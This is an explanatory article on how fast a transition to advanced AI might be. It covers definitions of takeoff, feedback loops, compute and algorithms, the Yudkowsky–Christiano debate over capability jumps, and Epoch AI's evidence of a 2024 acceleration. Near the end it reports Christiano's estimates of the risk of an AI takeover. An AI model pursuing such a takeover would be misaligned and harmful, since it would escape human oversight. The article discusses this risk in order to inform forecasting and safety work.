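# Slow and fast transitions to advanced AI: jumps in capability, feedback loops, compute and algorithmic progress

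## What makes a transition to advanced AI slow or fast

Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do some of the mental work that people are paid to do, and many researchers expect it to do nearly all of that work one day. The transition to advanced AI is the period between those two points. Writers on the subject usually call it the "takeoff", and they define its speed as how long AI takes to go from one stated level of ability or influence to a much higher one. Their categories range from minutes to centuries.

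Tom Davidson modelled the transition for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives practical reasons to care about its length. In a short transition, governments and companies have little time to notice signs of danger and respond. Safety researchers have little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. The technology also has less time to spread, so whoever leads at the start is more likely to end up with an overwhelming advantage.

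### When it starts, how long it lasts, how smooth it is

People use "slow" and "fast" to describe when the transition begins (which the field calls "timelines"), how long it lasts, or whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls progress continuous if someone extending the earlier trend would have predicted it, however steep the trend.

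In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, LessWrong writer Raemon complains that the term is confusing. Raemon had long taken a slow takeoff to mean one that needs more calendar time, but Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who popularized the phrase, used it to mean a smooth transition. Christiano also happened to expect the transition to come later. Raemon's weak guess is that a smooth transition would on average come sooner, because half-capable systems would already be helping to build their successors, whereas in a sharp transition AI would contribute little to AI research until near the end.

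Davidson finds the same trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually every cognitive task that people can. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a longer transition goes with an earlier arrival, for Raemon's reason. But nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, and if it is easy, then in Davidson's model it comes early and the transition is also short. An early arrival can therefore suggest either a long transition or a short one, depending on whether the forecaster holds the difficulty fixed.

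AI progress can be smooth without being slow. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months. If every later doubling also takes twelve months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take ten years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the same gain takes just under two years, and the tenth doubling takes about 17 hours. No real process could keep this up forever, but the curve has no jumps, and an observer who worked out the rule after three doublings could have predicted the rest.

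A transition can also be slow despite a large discontinuity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace's definition, which measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same gain. If a measure that grows by 10% a year leaps ten years' worth overnight (a factor of about 2.6) and then returns to 10%, a thousandfold gain still takes more than sixty years. It is a separate question whether AI capabilities will leap, as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against Christiano. The answer may depend on which past trend one extrapolates. Someone who extended the economic trend of the eighteenth century would have underestimated growth in the nineteenth.

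### Three ways to measure the transition

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, gives the best-known definitions of slow and fast transitions. Bostrom measures the time from the first machine of roughly human level to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls the transition slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These cut-offs are subjective, and Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use different ones. They measure a similar span but call the transition fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. The research group AI Impacts also notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

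Christiano preferred to define the speed of a transition by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a transition slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it begins its first doubling within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of about 3%, so even a "slow" transition would bring faster world growth than any in living memory. The test also allows for output never doubling within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels "no takeoff".

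Davidson extends the idea by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios are three, four and two. Davidson calls ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. In the historical estimates he uses, the ratios between 1100 and 1913 lie between two and three, and those since 1913 are all below two. By that standard, the Industrial Revolution was not fast. Only the agricultural revolution may have had a ratio above four.

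*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a problem with any test of this kind. AI might improve steadily for years while its share of the economy stays too small to move the total, so that growth is already explosive by the time the effect on world output is visible. A reply beneath the post, apparently by Christiano, works out where the boundary lies if AI simply substitutes for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit, which together with a little ordinary growth had already doubled the economy, so this history just counts as slow.

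If AI output grows faster than that, the transition counts as fast, even if the growth rate is steady throughout. For example, if AI output rises tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and AI has added about 12% to the world economy in the previous four years. The reply puts the chance of a fast transition at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when its writer first proposed the test, with almost all of that chance coming from scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. It also lists forces that could slow or speed up the transition. People and AI working together may produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which would slow it, and AI labour may flow disproportionately into AI research, which would speed it up.

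In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects more broadly to using gross domestic product (GDP) as a proxy for the speed of the transition. Davidson partly agrees, since economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Output may also lag because building a house, for example, takes materials and machines as well as thought. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital are held fixed.

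Davidson's main measure is the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if the switch would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority, and there was enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the workers. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might carry AI past 5%, while at 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. Automating 20% of tasks corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of added output, since about half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour and a fifth of that is $10 trillion.

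These definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2035 and all of them at the start of 2044, when the first system to match people across the board also appears. Six months later, a successor far surpasses all of humanity. Because companies adopt AI throughout, world output doubles between 2038 and 2042, and it first doubles within a single year during 2044. This transition is slow by Christiano's test, moderate by Bostrom's categories, and fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. By Davidson's measure it lasts nine years, about three times his model's median.

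Part of the disagreement is over which period to measure. The rest comes from what Davidson calls the difference between capability and impact. If regulators kept a suddenly capable AI out of most workplaces and relaxed the restrictions only over decades, a fast transition in capability would produce a slow one in impact. A slow transition in capability can also produce a fast one in impact, if businesses adopt advanced systems with much less delay than they adopted early ones. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capability and harder to forecast.

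### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Developers can improve an AI system by using more calculation ("compute") to train it, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute ("algorithmic progress"). Davidson combines the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Five years later, it spends 20 times as much on a new model, and each dollar buys 2.5 times as many operations. Physical compute has grown 20 × 2.5 = 50 times, to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Researchers have also found algorithms that reach a given result with a tenth of the operations, so effective compute has grown 10 × 50 = 500 times, to 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

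Because the factors multiply, a shortfall in one slows progress without stopping it. If the company's budget had stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still have brought a 25-fold gain. Multiplying the factors also makes it possible to estimate how long the transition will take. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute full automation needs than partial automation, then divides that gap by the average pace at which developers close it.

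Davidson's calculation treats a better algorithm as interchangeable with more chips, so it assumes that some amount of compute, however huge, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. A wholly new kind of method does not fit this assumption easily. The calculation also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise.

### Feedback loops and diminishing returns

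The pace of progress may change once AI takes part in AI research. Bostrom describes this pace as effort divided by difficulty. Effort is all the useful work that goes into making the system smarter, whoever does it, and difficulty is how hard the system is to improve further. A feedback loop exists when the improved system adds to the effort behind the next improvement.

Most such loops are weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the company saves about 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Nobody would notice the effect for a very long time. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and did most of their daily tasks, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive,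 and the loop would begin to matter. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

Diminishing returns counteract the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last. Suppose a new generation of AI doubles the research effort available. If the next gain of the same size needs one and a half times as much work as the last, it will take less time to achieve, but if it needs three times as much, it will take longer. The feedback loop therefore accelerates progress only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

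Investment can also create a feedback loop. CeSIA describes one in which AI earns more, investors respond by paying for more compute and research, and the resulting systems earn still more. Bostrom expected interest and investment to surge once machines reached human level. But it is uncertain how much extra funding would speed up progress. Public research funding for renewable energy rose steeply around the start of the 1980s, and *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little sign of this in the indicators of technical progress, some of which follow almost straight lines. This is one example, and the post makes fairly clear that it was chosen hastily, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress.

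### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Arguments about the pace of AI often cite a model's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then recorded how often AI models completed the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which refers to the time a person would need for the task, not how long o3 could work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also gives an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

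These figures are rough. METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, so a measured horizon of two hours might really be one or four, and the margin is larger for the newest models. The horizon also varies with the kind of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software and research.

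The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The ECI therefore places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model scores higher for doing well on harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners use them to compare students who took different exams.

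A single ECI value is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI concedes. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The choice of scale also affects how progress looks on a chart. The same series of models can form a nearly straight line in ECI points and a steeply rising curve in minutes of time horizon. The useful comparison is between the pace of progress in different periods on the same measure.

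Time horizon and ECI both measure what a model can do in tests, so they are evidence of how fast capabilities are advancing, but they don't measure effects on the economy. A model would score the same on both whether its developer never released it or a hundred million people used it.

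## Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether capabilities will jump

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, spent several weeks debating whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a program that redesigned itself would become a better designer with each round. He thought a few deep insights might take a small team's machine from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a vast stock of knowledge, which thousands of firms build up piece by piece and trade with one another. He also thought growth could be fast. Extrapolating from the arrival of farming and then of industry, he thought world output might one day double every few weeks or months, but he expected much of the world to grow together, with no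 single project far in front.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* is the best-known case against a jump. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out how to build, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one could, so the better one would arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly. Once the worse version earned money, investors would also pay for more research and competing teams would use up the easy improvements, leaving no large jump for one team to make.

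In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then debated it with Christiano. Their exchange begins with the essay's claim that the disagreement is mainly about the years before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) exists. Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy in those years, because regulation and slow-moving institutions could keep it out of house-building, medicine and much else until far more dangerous systems had arrived.

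### Chimpanzees and humans

The standard argument for a jump comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have built anything like cities and nuclear reactors. If such a modest change in the brain made such a difference in capability, a modest change to an AI system might do the same.

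Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and selected strongly for the abilities behind technology only late in the human line. He thinks progress was continuous once that selection began. Developers select AI systems for usefulness all along, so he expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to do a decent fraction of the valuable work a human-level system could do, although an actual chimpanzee can do almost none of it.

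Ngo criticised this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A weakness is that it depends on developers knowing what to select for. An ability might matter a great deal for general intelligence but do little to improve current test scores or products. Developers could then neglect it, as evolution did, and see abrupt progress once somebody trained for it. Ngo called the arguments on both sides speculative, and writing the post made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast transition.

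Another reply attributes the human advantage to culture. A chimpanzee learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, each generation could build on earlier discoveries, using a huge resource that had previously gone to waste. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI research has no untapped resource of this kind, which the essay puts at a factor of roughly a billion in the human case. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses many times the compute of the one before. If every generation uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier generations together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of the old work would add little. This weakens the analogy with human evolution, though a jump could still have some other cause.

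### Missing components and thresholds

One such cause would be a missing component. A car without a transmission can't move, even if it has every other part, and adding the transmission makes all the other parts useful at once. If general intelligence works like this, AI systems could stay mediocre for years and then become formidable when somebody adds the missing component.

Christiano thinks technologies rarely arrive in a sudden jump. A new method usually starts out worse than the one it eventually replaces, then overtakes it by improving faster. There were many bad automobiles before there were good ones, and he believes they replaced horses slowly. He allows for exceptions, such as a project whose fixed cost is a large share of the economy, since nobody can build a cheap, poor version of it first.

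People on Yudkowsky's side drew the opposite lesson from the automobile. Early cars were bad, so few people gave them money or attention, which left much room for rapid improvement once people did. An investor in horses and buggy whips would have been badly surprised, even though many bad cars came first. A small share of inventions also accounts for much of technology's total effect, so even rare leaps can decide what happens.

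The two sides disagree here partly because one is describing the technology and the other is describing what outsiders noticed. The same distinction applies to the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Someone at DeepMind with a chart of the program's playing strength would probably have seen a steady climb, but the victory seemed sudden to nearly everyone else. A smooth curve doesn't help outsiders prepare if they can draw it only afterwards, from one team's private measurements.

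Algorithms look like a promising place to find missing components, because one idea can change how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a million items by simple insertion takes up to about a trillion steps (n²), whereas merge sort takes about 20 million (n log₂ n), or 50,000 times fewer. But Christiano thinks such leaps are rare on problems people already care about, since researchers tend to find a tolerable algorithm early and then improve it slowly. He guesses that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, counted in orders of magnitude, and fairly smooth improvement for the other 90%, though he added that he didn't know the field deeply.

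Capabilities could also jump even if no component is missing, provided intelligence has a threshold of generality. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, distinguishes knowing how to do many things from being able to figure out things one doesn't know. A system that sometimes forms useful new concepts and sometimes catches its own mistakes will still accumulate errors if it runs long enough. A system that does both a little more reliably could keep building on its own discoveries indefinitely. In 2023 Byrnes judged that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, fell short of this. He found it plausible that once people widely knew how to build such a system, a version far above human ability would follow within a couple of years.

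The threshold could be sharp. Suppose each discovery leads, on average, to k more. If k is below 1, a chain started by one discovery will contain an average of 1/(1 − k) discoveries, which is ten when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the chain can grow without limit. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which physicists raised the average number of neutrons each neutron produced to just above 1.

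Christiano can also use this arithmetic to reply. The total climbs from ten to a hundred before k reaches the threshold, and those extra discoveries would be valuable, so developers would notice them and pay for more. They would be surprised only if k went from well below 1 to above it in a single step. The existence of a threshold doesn't determine how large the steps are, which was the original question.

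### Overhang

How far capabilities jump when someone finds a better algorithm depends partly on how much hardware already exists. Researchers call it a hardware overhang when the world has many more chips than a better algorithm would need. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI system, and then someone finds an algorithm that does the same work with a hundredth of the computation. The company can now run 100,000 copies without buying more chips. If the algorithm also makes each copy smarter, the company gets both gains at once.

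This argument works only if the new algorithm is very good when it first appears. The first version of a method is usually rough, and it has to compete for chips with older methods that engineers have spent years refining. Developers also don't leave large numbers of chips idle in the hope of a discovery. If algorithms improve every few months and developers use each improvement immediately, no large overhang builds up.

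An overhang is more plausible if the world buys enormous numbers of chips for one kind of AI and a different kind then turns out to use them much better. The new kind might still work poorly at first, but its developers wouldn't have to wait for factories to make more chips before scaling it up.

### A new paradigm

Whether today's AI will lead to AGI also affects what counts as evidence in this debate. In 2023 Christiano proposed revenue as a test. He expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He took the opposing view to allow any figure between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six orders of magnitude. He guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. That would rule out the lowest two orders of magnitude, a third of the outcomes the opposing view allowed, and so should shift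 the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards a slow transition. At $100 billion the factor would be three.

Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented a forecast for him. He said his belief in a fast transition implied nothing about the revenue of systems that he didn't regard as early forms of AGI, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Nobody would read that law as predicting that every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely. Christiano replied that Byrnes's belief did imply something about that revenue, because a transition is fast only if lesser systems don't transform the world first.

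Christiano is right that rising revenue is evidence against the view that AI will matter little until the last moment. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, since he could accept that LLMs might become as important as the internet and then level off. Revenue would have to grow well beyond what that level of importance would explain to seriously challenge his view.

Byrnes set out the fuller version in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects a new kind of AI that learns somewhat like the brain does, and he thinks that a fairly simple method lies at the core of human intelligence. People have learned to do quantum mechanics and run companies with the same kind of brain their Stone Age ancestors had. Byrnes guesses that once a system using this method does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen researchers could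 do that in two years at most. He also expects the method to need far less compute than LLMs do, so enough chips would already exist.

The obvious objection is Christiano's central reply, that mediocre brain-like systems should come first, earn some money and attract competitors. Byrnes can answer that mediocre versions may remain obscure as long as LLMs outperform them, and that the time between mediocre and superhuman versions may be too short for anybody to build a business on them. Nobody has built such a system, so his estimate of the remaining work is a guess about an unknown method. In 2023 he admitted that he might be wrong about the limits of LLMs. He still held the idea in a later interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, which presents brain-like AGI as the next generation of AI.

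### How often other technologies have jumped

Christiano's central reply is a claim about technology in general, so we can test it against the history of technology. AI Impacts collected past cases, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the span of the longest bridge, and traced its record over time. Grace measured discontinuities in years of past progress. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it exceeded a hundred years, and robust if the evidence for it was clear.

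Superconductors are a good example. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold, and since 1911 physicists have been looking for ones that work at higher temperatures. By 1986 the record had risen from about 4 degrees above absolute zero to about 35, or roughly 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree increase would have taken about 140 years.

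AI Impacts examined 37 trends and found ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities, and 53 more that caused smaller or less certain ones. The ten included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice the previous record. Most of the trends contained no large jumps, even though many covered a century or more.

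Ten events in 37 trends can't be read as the probability of a jump in AI. People had suggested some of the cases because they suspected a jump, which makes jumps look more common than they are. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a gain that AI Impacts put at about 7,000 years of progress. It found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, although the evidence on cost was weak. A jump on one measure may also have little practical effect for a long time. The superconducting ceramic of 1987 was brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital scanners still use older superconductors.

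Measuring jumps in years of progress also requires a much larger improvement where progress is already fast. A century of progress multiplies a measure by 2.7 if it improves by 1% a year, but by about 10³⁰ if it doubles every year. On a measure that doubles every year, an AI system could be a thousand times better than its predecessor and catch everybody unprepared, yet count as only ten years' progress.

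The study still gives Christiano some support, since someone who knew only that a technology was new should not expect a large jump in any given year. Yudkowsky's side replies that people use base rates when they lack specific knowledge, and that base rates could have been just as reassuring to someone investing in horses in the 1890s. This is a fair warning about relying on base rates, but it adds no specific knowledge about AI. That would have to come from the arguments about brains and thresholds.

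### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a nearer event they disagreed about, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school pupils write proofs for six hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano had first said less than 4%, but raised his figure after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal.

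In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same conditions as human contestants: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind reported a gold-medal score the same month, which the contest's own graders had marked.

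The terms were somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, and he objected to a rule in their chosen public challenge that required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, because this was more precise and was what he had been predicting. Yudkowsky had the better forecast on the broader question of what AI could do by 2025.

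Yudkowsky had given an AI win about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the gold medal is only weak evidence for his view. Christiano had said beforehand that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is the same factor of two. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and someone who had trusted Christiano three times as much should still favour him by three to two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have been even weaker evidence, because both men thought that outcome more likely (Christiano gave it at least 92% and Yudkowsky at most 84%).

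The bet was also a better test of how fast AI would improve than of whether it would jump. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. So a slightly worse system came before one that reached gold, as Christiano's argument predicts, but both came sooner than he expected. He had written in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast transition from 30% to perhaps 50%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

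### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

By November 2026, Christiano expected a much faster transition. He had led AI safety work for the US government and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In an interview with the podcaster Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

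He gave three public lectures in Toronto the same month, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He compared the risk of a takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real risk was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go quite so fast. He also said such numbers were his personal judgement and weren't based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events.

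thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the most obvious way he had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Two recent developments had changed his mind further. One was how well AI systems were doing at research in mathematics and computer science. The other was evidence from METR and the AI company Anthropic, which he read as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in six to twelve months. That doubling already allowed for diminishing returns and shortages of compute.

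Christiano expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, quickly raising both the amount and the quality of that work. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he used mathematics to show the Toronto audience what this might look like. He said AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also gets more investment, and automating it is a major goal of the leading companies. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

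None of this requires a missing component or a sudden threshold. Apart from the timing, thezvi finds the world Christiano describes very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. But a smooth acceleration this steep could still count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output soon began to double within a year, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling that a slow transition requires.

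## The acceleration of 2024 and what compute and algorithms contributed

AI capabilities began to improve faster around 2024, and on several measures the pace roughly doubled. The change came at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released two of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Researchers had already been scoring models for years, so their data show what a change of pace looks like and whether this one counts as a jump.

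### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers took the logarithm of the time horizon, so doublings at regular intervals form a straight line and an upward bend means the doublings are coming faster.

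They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line through all the data. The second allowed for a bend in the line, and the third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards with varying steepness. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A curve with more adjustable parts usually fits past data better, even if it predicts badly, so the researchers judged the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions against later models. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves each time, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

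On three of the four measures, the single straight line did worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The pair of separate lines predicted best across the three. The result held when the researchers counted only the main numbered releases from the three leading companies, and when they filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

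WeirdML was the only measure that a single line predicted best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused much of their recent training on that setup. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

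Epoch AI had already found weaker evidence of an acceleration in its data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But the same method also found an acceleration 38% of the time when it was run on artificial data that had none.

### A step up and a steeper slope

Epoch AI finds that reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

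The step was small by historical standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and Epoch AI gives o1-mini, released twelve weeks later in September, about 137. At 6 points a year, the best score should have risen by about a point and a half in that time. O1-mini was therefore roughly five points ahead of the old trend, which is equivalent to ten months of progress, though given the margin of error on its score, the lead could be anywhere from three months to a little over a year. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large only if it exceeded a hundred years of progress. The change in slope mattered more than the step because after two years it had added 16 points, about three times as much.

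These figures depend on the trend used as the baseline. Developers probably put most of their effort into reasoning models once they had them, so other models may have improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* compares periods instead of kinds of model, and finds a rise from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation each time a model answers.

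It is harder to tell whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, but the curves and the lines imply very different futures. So far the ECI is more consistent with a single change, since Epoch AI describes its rise from September 2024 to November 2026 as linear. Christiano, however, read evidence from METR and Anthropic as showing that the pace doubled again during 2026.

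The evidence doesn't fully support either side of the debate about jumps. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, someone who had extended the ECI trend at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated capabilities over the next year, which fits Christiano's picture of small steps. But the change in slope could not have been predicted from the old trend, and a forecast that uses the wrong slope is further off every year.

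### How a benchmark can create or hide a jump

Progress in 2024 could look much more dramatic on a single benchmark than on the ECI. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on it that year, and a preview of the company's o3 model scored about 76% in December, partly because it used far more computation per puzzle. The best released model's ECI score rose from 130 in June to 143 in December, which was fast but far less than the fifteenfold increase on ARC-AGI.

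The statistical model behind the ECI shows how this can happen. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores respond to capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100% and passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 ECI points and an α of 0.5, models with 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160 points would score about 1%, 8%, 50%, 92% and 99%. Each five-point rise in capability takes about four months at the recent pace. The score would stay near zero for most of the benchmark's history, rise from 8% to 92% in under nine months, and then level off.

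The flat ends of the curve can also hide a real jump in capability. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so their scores wouldn't show the difference in capability between them.

AI researchers had an earlier version of this argument. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. If an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11%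 of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per digit, the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%.

This explains the shape of the chart, but the jump can still matter. A ten-digit answer with one wrong digit may be useless, and a program with one serious bug may not run. For someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system, the all-or-nothing score can be the relevant one, even if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

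### The growth of training compute

Training compute has grown fairly steadily, so a sudden increase in compute does not explain the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of this growth comes from spending on training, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has also risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and multiplying the two rates gives growth of a little over fivefold a year.

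Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, developers would usually do better to wait and start with better chips and methods.

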